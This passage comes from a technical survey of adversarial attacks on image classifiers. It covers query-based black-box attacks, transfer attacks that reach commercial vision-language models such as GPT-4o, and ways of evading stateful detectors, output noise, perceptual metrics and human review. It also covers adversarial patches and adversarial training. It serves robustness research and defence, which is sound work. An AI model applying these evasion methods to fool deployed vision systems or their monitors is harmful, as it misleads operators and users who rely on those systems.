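Tramèr's group then took some of the training examples from other, fixed models, so that the network could no longer weaken them by changing its own gradient. The highest error rate under transfer attacks fell from 40.8% to 33.4% for Inception v3, and a larger network reached 27.0%. These figures held only for the transfer attacks of 2017. In an April 2020 note, the group reported that a newer attack cut the larger network's accuracy to 22% at 16/255, whereas the earlier attacks had left it at 73%. Resistance to transfer is therefore as easy to overestimate as white-box robustness.

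Newer defences did little better. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested nine of them, including k-winners-take-all, error-correcting codes and ensemble diversity. The attacker had some or all of the training images, relabelled them by querying the defended model, and then trained a surrogate. Seven of the nine improved security by less than 25% compared with no defence.

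### Measuring the slope one pixel at a time

The second method needs no surrogate. If the target returns scores, the attacker can measure the slope for pixel value i by raising it slightly, lowering it slightly, and comparing the results:

gᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here f is the quantity that the attacker wants to change, such as the lead of the correct class, h is a small number, and eᵢ is 1 for value i and 0 for all the others. This is the finite-difference estimate. It is accurate if f is smooth, but it takes two queries for each value:

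- A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so one gradient costs 6,144 queries.
- A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of Inception v3, has 268,203 values, so one gradient costs 536,406 queries.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) mentions a commercial image classifier that charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries. At that price, a single gradient for the larger image would cost about $1,300, and an iterative attack needs a new gradient at every step.

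ZOO, the attack from Chen and colleagues' paper, estimates the gradient for only 128 values at a time and updates those values immediately. For large photographs, it also searches for a perturbation of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to cover the image, which reduces the number of values from 268,203 to 3,072.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ZOO's untargeted attacks succeeded on every image, with perturbations almost as small as those of the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack (an average L2 size of 0.20 against 0.18 on CIFAR-10). On Inception v3, with a limit of 192,000 slope estimates per image, or about 384,000 queries, ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of images, with perturbations about three times as large as the white-box ones. One difficult targeted attack, making the model classify a bagel as a grand piano, took over 15,000 rounds of 128 estimates, or nearly four million queries, before it first succeeded.

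### Measuring it in random directions

Ilyas and colleagues change all the pixels at once, in random directions. The method is a form of natural evolution strategies, or NES:

g ≈ (1 / 2nσ) Σ [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

Each uᵢ is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution, one for every pixel value, and σ is a small step size. The sum moves towards uᵢ if f rises in that direction and away from it if f falls. With enough directions, the errors cancel and the average approaches the gradient. Fifty pairs require 100 queries, however large the image is.

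The estimate for each weight is noisy because the effects of all the other pixels are mixed into it. The linear classifier's weights all have a magnitude of 0.01, but with 50 pairs the random error in each estimate is about 0.078, so the estimate has the right sign only about 55% of the time.

A sign step moves all 3,072 values, so even a small majority of correct signs lowers the score. A step with the estimated signs lowers it by about a tenth as much as a step with the exact gradient, but uses about a sixtieth of the queries. If the attacker used the same 100 queries to test 50 values one at a time, they would know those 50 signs exactly, but moving only those values by the same amount would lower the score by about a sixth as much as the estimated step. The random errors in the estimate also differ from step to step, so they partly cancel over a long attack.

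Ilyas's group used these estimates in PGD to make targeted attacks on Inception v3 at ε = 0.05. With access to all the probabilities, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images and took a median of 11,550 queries.

Many services return less than this. If the attacker sees only the top class and its score, the chosen wrong class does not appear in the output for the original image. So the attacker starts from a picture of the wrong class and gradually moves it towards the original, while keeping the wrong class as the top result. This took a median of 49,624 queries and succeeded on 93.6% of images.

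The group used a version of this attack on Google's Cloud Vision service, which returned a varying list of labels with scores that were not probabilities. With ε = 0.1, they made the service label a photograph of skiers "dog" with a score of 91%. Cloud Vision was Google's own product, unlike the digit classifiers that Papernot's group had ordered.

### Using only the labels

An attacker who sees labels but no scores can estimate a score from the labels. Ilyas's group add small random noise to the current image 50 times and count how often the model still returns the wrong label. An image far inside the wrong class keeps that label more often than one near the boundary, so the count can stand in for the probability. Each estimate takes 50 queries instead of one, which roughly accounts for the rise in the median number of queries from 49,624 to 2.7 million.

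Later attacks use labels far more efficiently. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, start from any image with a wrong label, even one with a large perturbation, and repeat three steps:

1. Search along the straight line to the original image, halving the interval each time, until the current image lies almost on the boundary.
2. Add many small random changes to this image, and ask for the label each time. Average the changes, counting those that give a wrong label as positive and the others as negative. The average points away from the correct class.
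3. Take a step in that direction, which makes room to move closer to the original.

On the boundary, even a tiny change can alter the label, so each answer is informative. The earlier Boundary Attack also moved along the boundary, but it threw away every random change that lost the wrong label. For an undefended ImageNet network, ResNet-50, the median L∞ sizes were:

| Queries | Boundary Attack, untargeted | HopSkipJump, untargeted | HopSkipJump, targeted |
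|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.262 | 0.057 | 0.329 |
| 5,000 | 0.234 | 0.017 | 0.219 |
| 20,000 | 0.030 | 0.007 | 0.091 |

With 5,000 labels, the untargeted attack's perturbation was already well below the common budget of 0.031, while a targeted attack's was still far above it after 20,000. Removing the scores from the output therefore makes an attack harder but does not prevent it.

### Searching without a gradient

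Gradient masking can also spoil an estimated gradient. If a distilled network returns a probability of exactly 1 before and after a tiny change, the estimated gradient is zero, like the true gradient. *NATTACK*, a 2019 paper on black-box attacks, found that NES worked better on some networks than on others, and suggests that this is because its estimates become unstable when a network's output is not smooth. A larger step size or the label-only approach can help.

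*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. The L∞ version first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted by +ε or −ε in every colour. It then repeatedly picks a random square, shifts each of its colours by +ε or −ε, and keeps the change only if it reduces the lead of the correct class. The squares get smaller as the attack continues.

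Squares work well because convolutional layers process small square patches, so a compact block of changed pixels can affect a whole patch. When the researchers changed the same number of scattered pixels instead, the average number of queries on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 339.

At ε = 0.05, the untargeted attack needed an average of 197 queries on Inception v3, 73 on ResNet-50 and 31 on VGG-16. The median for VGG-16 was one query, so the initial stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images on which the attack succeeded.

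These are the costs of the attacks on Inception v3:

| Attack | Output needed | Goal | Size of perturbation | Queries per image | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | All scores | Any wrong label | Average 1.20 (L2) | Up to about 384,000 | 88.9% |
| NES | All scores | Chosen label | 0.05 (L∞) | Median 11,550 | 99.2% |
| NES | Top score | Chosen label | 0.05 (L∞) | Median 49,624 | 93.6% |
| NES | Label | Chosen label | 0.05 (L∞) | Median 2.7 million | 90% |
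| Square Attack | All scores | Any wrong label | 0.05 (L∞) | Median 24 | 99.7% |

Part of the gap between NES and Square Attack arises because the NES attacks were targeted.

Square Attack also found adversarial examples that PGD missed because the gradient was masked. Andriushchenko's group attacked an MNIST network adversarially trained in the L∞ norm, using perturbations with an L2 norm of at most 2.5. The network's accuracy was 36.0% under PGD with 100 restarts and 2.4% under a single run of Square Attack.

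### Targeted transfer and commercial models

Transfer works much less well when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. In Chen and Zhang's CIFAR-10 tests, examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack on a surrogate fooled the target 25.3% of the time when any wrong label counted, but produced the chosen label only 5.3% of the time. A change that makes both models less likely to label an image a cat may make only the surrogate more likely to label it a ship.

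Attacking several surrogates at once helps, because a perturbation that fools all of them is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one. Ilyas and colleagues describe an earlier attack of this kind on Clarifai, a commercial image-recognition service. The attack computed its examples without querying the service, but only 18% of the targeted examples transferred.

Recent work applies the same idea to vision-language models, which answer questions about images or caption them. The attacker perturbs the image so that the model describes something that is not there. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) computes perturbations on image encoders, which turn images into numbers for the rest of the model. For commercial targets, it combines several surrogates and randomly changes the input during the attack. The paper reports better results than earlier transfer methods on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0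 Flash and GPT-5.4.

*SGHA-Attack* (2026) cites another paper whose title reports a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. That is far above the 18% for Clarifai, but the two rates are not directly comparable. A classifier either gives the chosen label or does not, whereas a caption can be partly wrong, so a success rate for captions depends on both the perturbation budget and how much of the description has to change for the attack to count as a success.

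### Limits on queries

Once an attacker has a surrogate model, they can perturb any number of images without further queries to the target model. A query attack needs new queries for each image, so usage limits constrain it more.

In 2019, Google's vision service allowed 1,800 requests per minute. At that rate, the NES attack's 11,550 queries take about six and a half minutes, and the 2.7 million queries of its label-only version take 25 hours. A rate limit therefore seriously hinders some attacks but barely slows others, such as an untargeted Square Attack with a few dozen queries.

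A defender can also watch for suspicious queries, because these attacks send many slightly different versions of one image. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports that its detector stopped the attacks of the time. It also reports that attackers who know about the detector can disguise their queries by changing the brightness or rescaling the pixel values, which increases the distance between queries. The label-only NES attack worked better with these changes than with its original random noise. Papernot's group adds that an attacker can spread the queries over several accounts.

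### When noise in the output is an obstacle

A defender can also add random noise to the outputs, as *Output Randomization* (2021) proposes. How much this hurts the attacker depends on how large the noise is compared with the change the attacker is trying to measure.

Suppose the linear classifier adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to its score. An attacker who changes one pixel by 0.0001 in each direction must detect a difference of 0.000002, while the noise in that difference is about 0.0014. The attacker would have to average about 500,000 measurements to make the noise as small as the signal. If the attacker changes the pixel by 0.1 instead, the difference is 0.002, and a single pair of queries gives the right sign about 92% of the time. In a deep network, the slope may change over such a wide interval, so the attacker cannot always overcome noise by using a larger change.

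Label-only attacks are especially sensitive to noise. On MNIST, HopSkipJump needs about 15 halvings to find the boundary. If 5% of the labels are wrong, at least one of those 15 labels is more likely than not to be wrong, and one error can send the search to the wrong place.

Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, measured the effect by replacing some labels at random. Their attack, PopSkipJump, estimates how noisy the answers are near the current image and asks only as many questions as it needs. The table gives the median L2 size divided by the square root of the number of pixels:

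| Wrong labels | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, best of three answers | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Repeating each query three times and taking the majority answer reduces an error rate of 5% to about 0.7%, which removes most of the noise's effect on the attack. At 10%, the majority is still wrong 2.8% of the time, so the attacker needs more repetitions or a better method. A defender who tested only the original HopSkipJump would conclude that the noise had made the perturbation six times as large.

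Simon-Gabriel's group also tested defences that add randomness inside the model, such as switching off random parts of the network, adding noise to the image, or cropping and resizing it at random. PopSkipJump found perturbations about as small as those for the same networks without the randomness, though at high noise levels it sometimes needed a million queries. Such randomness can therefore stop an attacker who can make only a few queries, but it adds almost no robustness against one who can make many.

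Averaging works here because the noise changes each time the attacker repeats a query. If the defender fixes the noise for each image, repeating a query gives the same error. The attacker would then have to average over slightly different images, which helps only if their errors differ and the model's noise-free output stays nearly the same.

The defender can't add unlimited noise, because ordinary users receive it too. Replacing 5% of the labels at random makes an otherwise perfect classifier wrong on one image in 20. Noise also does nothing against an attacker who computes perturbations on public models and sends the target only the finished images.

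## Does a larger perturbation have to be visible, and does a visible one stop the attack?

Even if a defence forces the attacker to make a larger change, that does little to protect an image classifier unless people can see the change and someone acts on it.

### Norms compared with human judgement

The norms L1, L2 and L∞ all belong to one family, the Lp norms:

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ |δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them measured perturbations with pixel p-norms. About a fifth of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no reason.

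A norm can stand in for human vision only if images that look alike are close in the norm and images that are close in the norm look alike. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) argue in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* that neither is true.

Earlier work on rotated and shifted images had already disproved the first condition, that a large perturbation must be visible. In one example, a small photograph of a dog still looks like the same dog after a slight turn and shift, but a network labels it a cat. The perturbation changed at least 3,010 of the image's 3,072 values, had an L2 size of at least 15.83, and changed at least one value by 0.87 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

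To test the second condition, Sharif's group ran three online studies with 399 participants, who had to say which of ten classes each picture showed. Some participants saw untouched images, and others saw adversarial examples designed to stay recognisable. A third group saw images that the researchers had changed by about the same amount, but in a way meant to mislead people as well as the model. The table gives the share of correct answers:

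| Size of change | Untouched | Designed to stay recognisable | Designed to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, just under 5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

Two changes of the same size can therefore look completely different to people. However, the perturbation budgets were large. An L∞ size of 0.1 is about three times the common 8/255, and Sharif and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to mislead people at lower thresholds. They also asked people what each picture showed, not whether it looked altered. The study behind the 14.29% threshold for digits has the same weakness.

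To measure visibility directly, Sen's group showed participants photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and let them press a key to strengthen a change until the picture looked just noticeably different from the original. The ten kinds of change included perturbations from the one-step sign method and PGD. The researchers kept the data of 42 participants who had passed every attention check.

If a norm matched perception, every just-noticeable version of a photograph would have the same size in that norm. The medians instead differed widely (pixel values here run from 0 to 255):

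- In L1, people noticed a change to 96 scattered pixels of the panda at a size of 8,928, but the one-step perturbation only at 1,068,581, about 120 times as large.
- In L2, they noticed the PGD perturbation of the macaw at 1,049, and a shift of every value in the picture at 4,402.
- In L∞, they noticed a changed rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels in the cat photograph at 35, and a changed square of 101 by 101 pixels at 12.

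No Lp norm can fully account for when people notice a change, because none of them takes account of where the changed pixels are. Two of the changes to the cat photograph each shifted 288 red values by the same amount, a, so for any given a they had the same size, a × 288^(1/p). People noticed the change at a median of a = 62 when those values were scattered, but at 37 when they were around the cat's eyes.

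A larger change was sometimes harder to see. People noticed a shift in the panda photograph at a median of 9.5 when it applied to every value, but at a median of 6 when it applied only to the central square. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's edge stood out against the black and white fur.

The L3 norm came closest to the participants' judgements, but the fit was still poor. Three photographs are a small sample, though large enough to show that no Lp norm measures visibility exactly. A norm works better as a rough measure when the changes compared are of one kind. In Redgrave and Czajka's study of bird photographs, which used a single kind of attack, people noticed perturbations more often as the L∞ budget grew. A defender who forces up the size of one kind of perturbation may make it more visible, but the attacker can switch to another kind.

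### Hiding the change in busy regions

The standard iterative attack changes plain sky as much as dense foliage, although patterns are much easier to see in the sky. Göpfert and colleagues make use of this by multiplying each step by a strength E between 0 and 1, which differs from pixel to pixel:

xᵢⱼₖ ← xᵢⱼₖ − ε · Eᵢⱼ · sign(∂J/∂xᵢⱼₖ)

Here i and j give the pixel's position, k is the colour, and J is the loss for the wrong class that the attacker wants, so each step lowers it. The strength depends on the local entropy, which measures how varied the grey levels around a pixel are:

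S = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the grey levels in the neighbourhood, and p is the share of pixels at each level. A patch of uniform sky has one grey level with a share of 1, so its entropy is 0. A patch of foliage with 16 equally common levels has an entropy of 4, using base-2 logarithms. The researchers attacked only pixels whose local entropy was above a cut-off.

An attack can work on part of an image because a convolutional network uses features from the whole image, and a feature's strength matters more than its exact location. In a demonstration with random strength maps, Göpfert's group made a network label images "slug" with over 99% certainty. This took 14 steps at an average strength of 0.43, 17 steps at 0.14 and 86 steps at 0.04. The pixels still under attack have to change more, so the L∞ size can increase while the perturbation becomes harder to see.

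The group then tested 80 ImageNet photographs on 35 people. For each photograph, they made one adversarial example with the basic iterative method and one with the entropy-weighted version. Both examples made Inception v3 give a chosen wrong label with 99% certainty. Participants saw each original paired with itself and with each of its two adversarial examples. The pairs appeared in random order for five seconds each, and participants answered "identical" or "different".

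On average, they called the standard versions identical to the originals less than half the time, and the weighted versions more than half the time. The averages were about 2.29 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d), which is a very large effect.

Participants in Göpfert and colleagues' study noticed some of the weighted perturbations, since they answered "identical" significantly more often when the two pictures were identical. This contradicts the study's conclusion that people do not perceive the weighted versions as different from the originals. However, participants saw the original beside each altered picture, and an operator at work would not have the original to compare.

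The more serious limitation is that Inception v3 was undefended. A small perturbation is enough to fool such a model, so the attacker can leave much of the picture unchanged. If fooling a defended model takes a much larger perturbation, the busy regions may not have enough room to hide it. Göpfert's group left this question open.

Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence that people do notice attacks on a defended model. In *SCOOTER*, they tested six attacks that have no norm budget and are designed to make natural-looking changes. Three alter colours and three use diffusion models, which generate images. The target was a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against L∞ perturbations of 4/255.

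Each of 346 participants rated 50 untouched photographs and 50 adversarial examples on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). The computer picked the images at random, so participants rarely had the original for comparison. An attack passed if the study could show that the average rating of its images was within 0.2 points of the average for real photographs, but none of the six attacks passed.

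This is a realistic test in some respects, and its result supports the defender. But the participants knew that some pictures had been altered and had just practised spotting such pictures. They were unsure about real photographs too, rating them only 0.92 on average in the first experiment. An attacker can also generate many adversarial examples and send the most convincing one, so the average image doesn't need to pass.

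### Measuring visibility with a network

Since norms fit human vision poorly, a defender can try to set the budget with a perceptual metric, which is a formula or network that scores how different two images look to people. An older formula, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness, contrast and local structure, and gives identical images a score of 1. Sharif and colleagues show that it can fail badly. A portrait scored 0.95 against a copy with another person's face swapped in, but only 0.87 against a copy with some added noise. A photograph of a horse scored 0.36 against a slightly shifted copy.

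Newer metrics use neural networks. The best known is LPIPS, short for "learned perceptual image patch similarity". It works as follows:

1. Run both images through a network trained to classify photographs, such as AlexNet.
2. Record the activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next.
3. Rescale them so that no position in the image and no large layer dominates, and join them into one long list φ(x) for each image.
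4. Take the Euclidean distance between the two lists: d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

Some versions also weight the activations to fit human judgements.

Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, used LPIPS and SSIM to measure the perceptual distance of attacks that a single norm cannot compare. They combined faint noise with small rotations, shifts and local bending of the image. Bending has a strong effect at edges but almost none in flat areas, where noise still works. The combined attacks caused far more errors than either kind alone, at the same or lower perceptual distance. Networks trained against one kind were still vulnerable to the other.

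Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, built a defence on the image-distance metric LPIPS. They first checked the metric against human judgement. People saw two pictures for one second each, with a short blank screen in between, and said whether they were the same. The study collected about 14,000 answers on seven types of attack, each at three sizes. An attack's average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed it. This correlation is strong, but it is based on averages, so it is weaker evidence about single images.

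Their defence, perceptual adversarial training (PAT), trains the model on adversarial examples within an LPIPS budget. To find them, the attacker maximises

L(x′) − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

where L is the lead of the best wrong class over the correct one. The penalty is zero while the image stays within the budget ε and grows once it goes beyond. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses the same idea the other way round. Laidlaw's group call the full version the Lagrangian perceptual attack and use a faster variant for training.

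They tested the defence on 100 ImageNet classes. The table compares it with ordinary adversarial training in the L∞ and L2 norms:

| Attack | Trained on L∞ | Trained on L2 | PAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 75.3% | 72.6% |
| L∞ | 55.7% | 46.1% | 45.0% |
| L2 | 3.7% | 41.0% | 37.7% |
| Changes to JPEG compression data | 10.8% | 56.6% | 53.0% |
| Moving pixels slightly | 4.6% | 22.8% | 51.3% |
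| Recolouring | 37.5% | 31.2% | 45.1% |
| Whichever of the five works | 0.5% | 12.3% | 32.5% |
| Lagrangian perceptual attack | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.4% |

PAT trained on none of the five attacks, but it kept 32.5% accuracy against an attacker who could choose any of them. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that LPIPS gives similar distances to different kinds of change that are about equally visible. One moderate LPIPS budget can therefore cover all five attacks, whereas an L2 or L∞ budget would have to be huge. This is the strongest argument for a perceptual defence, because a real attacker can also choose a kind of change that the defender did not expect.

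In the last row, where the attacker optimises directly within the LPIPS budget, PAT keeps only 2.4% accuracy. The best model on CIFAR-10 kept 9.8%. If LPIPS is a fair measure of visibility, nearly every image still has an adversarial example that people would find hard to see. Otherwise, the budget did not limit visibility as the defender intended, and the attacker may have used visible changes that the metric underestimated.

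### Attacking the metric

LPIPS is a neural network, so an attacker can compute the gradient of its distance with respect to every pixel. The attacker can then look for a faint change that LPIPS scores as large, which causes a false alarm, or an obvious change that it scores as small, which lets a visible perturbation pass as invisible.

Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) produced the first kind of error in *R-LPIPS*. They searched within an L∞ budget of 0.05 for the change that moved LPIPS's internal features the most. Nearly all the test images ended up with an LPIPS distance above 0.5, the level at which the group expects people to notice a difference. They describe a change of 0.05 as nearly imperceptible, but that is about 13/255, and Redgrave and Czajka's participants spotted over 80% of perturbations at 8/255. Some of the changes that LPIPS scored as noticeable may therefore have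 been visible.

Tests that compare pictures give clearer evidence. People see a reference image and two altered versions, and choose the one that looks closer to the reference. A good similarity metric makes the same choice. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) shows that barely visible perturbations can reverse a metric's choice.

Researchers have tried to make the metrics robust. R-LPIPS is a version of LPIPS trained adversarially. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *LipSim*, instead built a metric from a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1, which provides a certificate that no perturbation below a certain L2 size can change the metric's choice.

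Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, compared these metrics under a stronger test. They changed the reference image by at most 4/255 in L∞ and counted how often each metric still agreed with people. Their own metric starts from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They gave its image network adversarial training and then tuned it on human judgements. DreamSim, also tuned on human judgements, combines three ordinary image networks. NIGHTS and BAPPS are two collections of human choices:

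| Metric | NIGHTS, no attack | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, no attack | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 96.2% | 0.5% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| R-LPIPS | 71.6% | 16.2% | 72.8% | 7.0% |
| LipSim | 85.1% | 32.8% | 73.1% | 7.0% |
| Robust CLIP | 95.0% | 87.2% | 74.7% | 29.2% |

Random guessing would give 50%. Only the robust CLIP metric stayed above that, and only on NIGHTS, which contains synthetic pictures that differ in things like pose, colour and the number of objects. On BAPPS, which contains small, distorted patches of real photographs and is closer to the task of judging adversarial perturbations, even the best metric did much worse than chance.

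Croce's group checked for signs of gradient masking. Large perturbations reduced the accuracy to zero, extra steps made little difference, and the gradient-free Square Attack did no better, so the improvement on NIGHTS is probably real. It came from adversarial training, the same method that makes classifiers more robust, so a defender who relies on a perceptual metric has to secure a second network.

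A change of metric also makes results hard to compare. The *R-LPIPS* paper attacked the CIFAR-10 models from Laidlaw's group with the same numerical budget of 0.5, but measured it with R-LPIPS instead of LPIPS. The best model's accuracy fell from 9.8% to 0.2%. But R-LPIPS generally gives much smaller distances for the same picture, so the attacker could probably change the pictures more. Ghazanfari and colleagues describe the perturbations as invisible based on example pictures and did not test them on people.

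Two papers from October 2026 are similarly cautious about these scores. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine measures of image quality, because different measures can give conflicting results on adversarial images and an attacker can optimise against any one of them. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) treats a lower LPIPS score only as lower measured distortion, not as evidence that people cannot see the change.

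### Detectors in place of viewers

A defender can also replace the human viewer with a detector, a program that checks each input for signs of a perturbation and rejects suspicious ones. Many detectors are networks trained to tell clean images from adversarial examples, and others use statistical tests. Detectors often work well against attackers who don't know about them.

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* and defeated all of them by changing the attacker's loss function. Suppose that the detector computes a score D(x) and raises an alarm whenever the score is above zero. The attacker can add this score to the Carlini-Wagner attack as a second penalty:

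minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ) + c′ · max( D(x + δ), 0 )

The first penalty is zero when the classifier gives the wrong label, and the second is zero when the detector does not flag the input. If D is differentiable, gradient descent can reduce both penalties together. If it is not, the attacker can replace it with a differentiable approximation, as in attacks on other defences that mask gradients.

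In the two-input model from earlier, a detector can catch known attacks while barely increasing the minimum perturbation needed to evade it. The model makes a mistake when g = 1.2 + 0.2a − b − ab falls below zero, and the smallest perturbation that reaches this boundary is near (0.44, 0.90), with an L2 size of 0.997. Suppose the defender adds a detector that raises an alarm whenever b is above 0.8, so that D = b − 0.8. It catches this perturbation and the one at (0.5, 1) that PGD found. But with b = 0.8, g is 0.4 − 0.6a, which reaches zero at a ≈ 0.67. The attacker can therefore use (0.67, 0.8), whose size of 1.04 is only about 4% above the original minimum.

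A detector's usefulness therefore depends on whether the attacker can respond to it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attack method that ignores the defender's model always produces the same distribution of images, so a defender can collect examples and learn to recognise them. Once the attacker takes the detector into account, there is no fixed distribution to learn. A detector trained on known attacks can stop people who reuse them, and the defender can retrain it when new attacks appear, but it gives no security against an attacker who adapts to it.

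Large AI models can also act as detectors. Fazlija and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, consistently flagged the images from four of their six attacks. Newer models may do better, but none of those attacks was designed to deceive GPT-4o.

Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's judgement, which gives a human viewer one advantage over all these programs. But an attacker can use a perceptual metric as a rough surrogate for the viewer, just as a surrogate model replaces a hidden classifier. The entropy weighting used by Göpfert's group is a simple version of this, and it needed no access to the participants.

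### Attackers who do not need to hide

A perturbation that everyone can see doesn't hinder the attacker if nobody objects to it. Gilmer and colleagues classify attackers by what they are free to submit. Visibility itself is an obstacle only to the most restricted attacker, who must make an invisible change to a given input. Others may make any change that preserves the content, or submit any input that looks normal, any input that carries a certain message, or any input at all.

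Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can add a wide border or crop the picture oddly to try to get past a program that recognises copyrighted video, as long as the stream remains watchable. Pirates already use such methods. Viewers can see the change, but they want the attack to succeed. A spammer who sends an advertisement as a picture can draw it from scratch, so there is no original to compare it with. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by face recognition can hold anything up to the camera, because the owner isn't there.

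Gilmer's group attacked the MNIST network that Mądry's group had trained to resist L∞ perturbations of up to 0.3, then the strongest defence on that test set. They did not try to hide the changes, and their attack could alter anything except the digit and a narrow margin around it. The digits stayed easy to read, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%.

A second attack drew a straight line across the digit at a random angle. It used no gradient or knowledge of the network and took a median of six queries to find an error. MNIST makes such attacks easy because the background is plain, but an attacker could also mark the unimportant parts of a photograph by hand.

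Some attackers need no perturbation. They can submit ordinary images until the model makes a mistake, a method Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. The CIFAR-10 network from Mądry's group, which Sharif and colleagues used in their studies, classifies 87.3% of untouched test images correctly, so an attacker who submits random test images would need about eight attempts on average to find an error. The successful image doesn't look suspicious, and a defence that lowers accuracy on clean images makes this attack easier.

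### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch is a small, conspicuous area that the attacker can change without limit, leaving the rest of the picture unchanged. Tom Brown, Dandelion Mané and colleagues introduced the method in *Adversarial Patch* in 2017. They optimised one patch over many photographs, positions, sizes and angles, using the same averaging of gradients that defeats randomised defences, so the patch works in scenes the attacker has never seen. When they put a patch printed as a sticker on a table beside a banana, the classifier's output changed from "banana" to "toaster".

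Defences against faint perturbations do not cover adversarial patches. A 50 by 50 pixel patch takes up 5% of a 224 by 224 picture, but its pixels can change by almost the full range from 0 to 1, far beyond an L∞ budget of 0.031. Perceptual budgets exclude patches too. Laidlaw and colleagues leave them out of their definition of an attack because people can see them, even though the true class of the picture stays the same.

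Patches also work on physical objects, where the attacker cannot edit the image file. Researchers have fooled classifiers by putting stickers on stop signs. But Gilmer's group doubt that a real attacker would use stickers, since it is easier to put a bag over the sign or knock it down. A self-driving car has to cope with missing and fallen signs anyway, so a classifier that resists subtle changes to a sign would solve only a small part of the problem.

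### Where people do look

Visibility matters if a person reviews each input before the system acts on it. A guard at a checkpoint, for example, can compare a visitor with the photograph the face-recognition system matched. In such cases, a model that only an obvious disguise can fool is safer than one that a faint pattern can fool.

People may also notice changes to a physical object on public view. Every passer-by can see a sticker on a road sign, and somebody may report it or clean it off, whereas an altered image file may never appear on anyone's screen. Forcing the attacker to make a larger change therefore helps the defender here, although a car may misread the sign before anyone removes the sticker.

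Gilmer and colleagues object that human review often makes adversarial perturbations a poor choice for an attacker. A bank teller who compares a cheque with the recorded amount will notice if the machine has misread it, so a fraudster may do better with an ordinary forgery. If a traffic camera misreads a number plate, the driver wrongly fined can contest the fine, and a person will look at the photograph. The car's owner would prefer a method that also defeats the human reviewer, such as a spray meant to overexpose the plate in photographs. Similarly, the guard at the checkpoint might face a high-quality mask instead of strange glasses.

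Human review also takes a lot of labour at a large scale. If an online service receives a million images a day and a reviewer spends five seconds on each, the work takes almost 1,400 hours a day. Suppose that one image in 10,000 is adversarial, and that reviewers spot 80% of those but wrongly suspect 4% of the others. Each day they would flag 80 adversarial images and about 40,000 ordinary ones. These rates are close to what people achieved in the study of bird photographs and in the one by Laidlaw's group, where 4.1% of answers to identical pairs were "different". A reviewer with nothing to compare each image with would probably do worse. Checking every input is more practical at a staffed entrance, where a guard already looks at each of the few visitors.

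## Which defences really enlarge the perturbation needed, and what does that buy?

Some defences do enlarge the minimum perturbation, and the main evidence comes from models trained on adversarial examples. Two of the nine defences that Athalye's group examined in 2018 survived, and both use this kind of training. An attacker can compute the gradient of such a model and follow it as usual, but on many images the attack finds no adversarial example within the perturbation budget, and years of stronger attacks have found few more.

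### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the average loss small even after an attacker has perturbed every image:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over the training images. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which is to find the most damaging perturbation within the budget. The outer minimum is the defender's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the defender approximates it with PGD:

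1. Take a small batch of training images.
2. Run a few steps of PGD on each one, against the network as it currently is.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, using their original labels.
4. Adjust the weights to lower that loss.
5. Move on to the next batch and compute new perturbations, because the old ones fitted the old weights.

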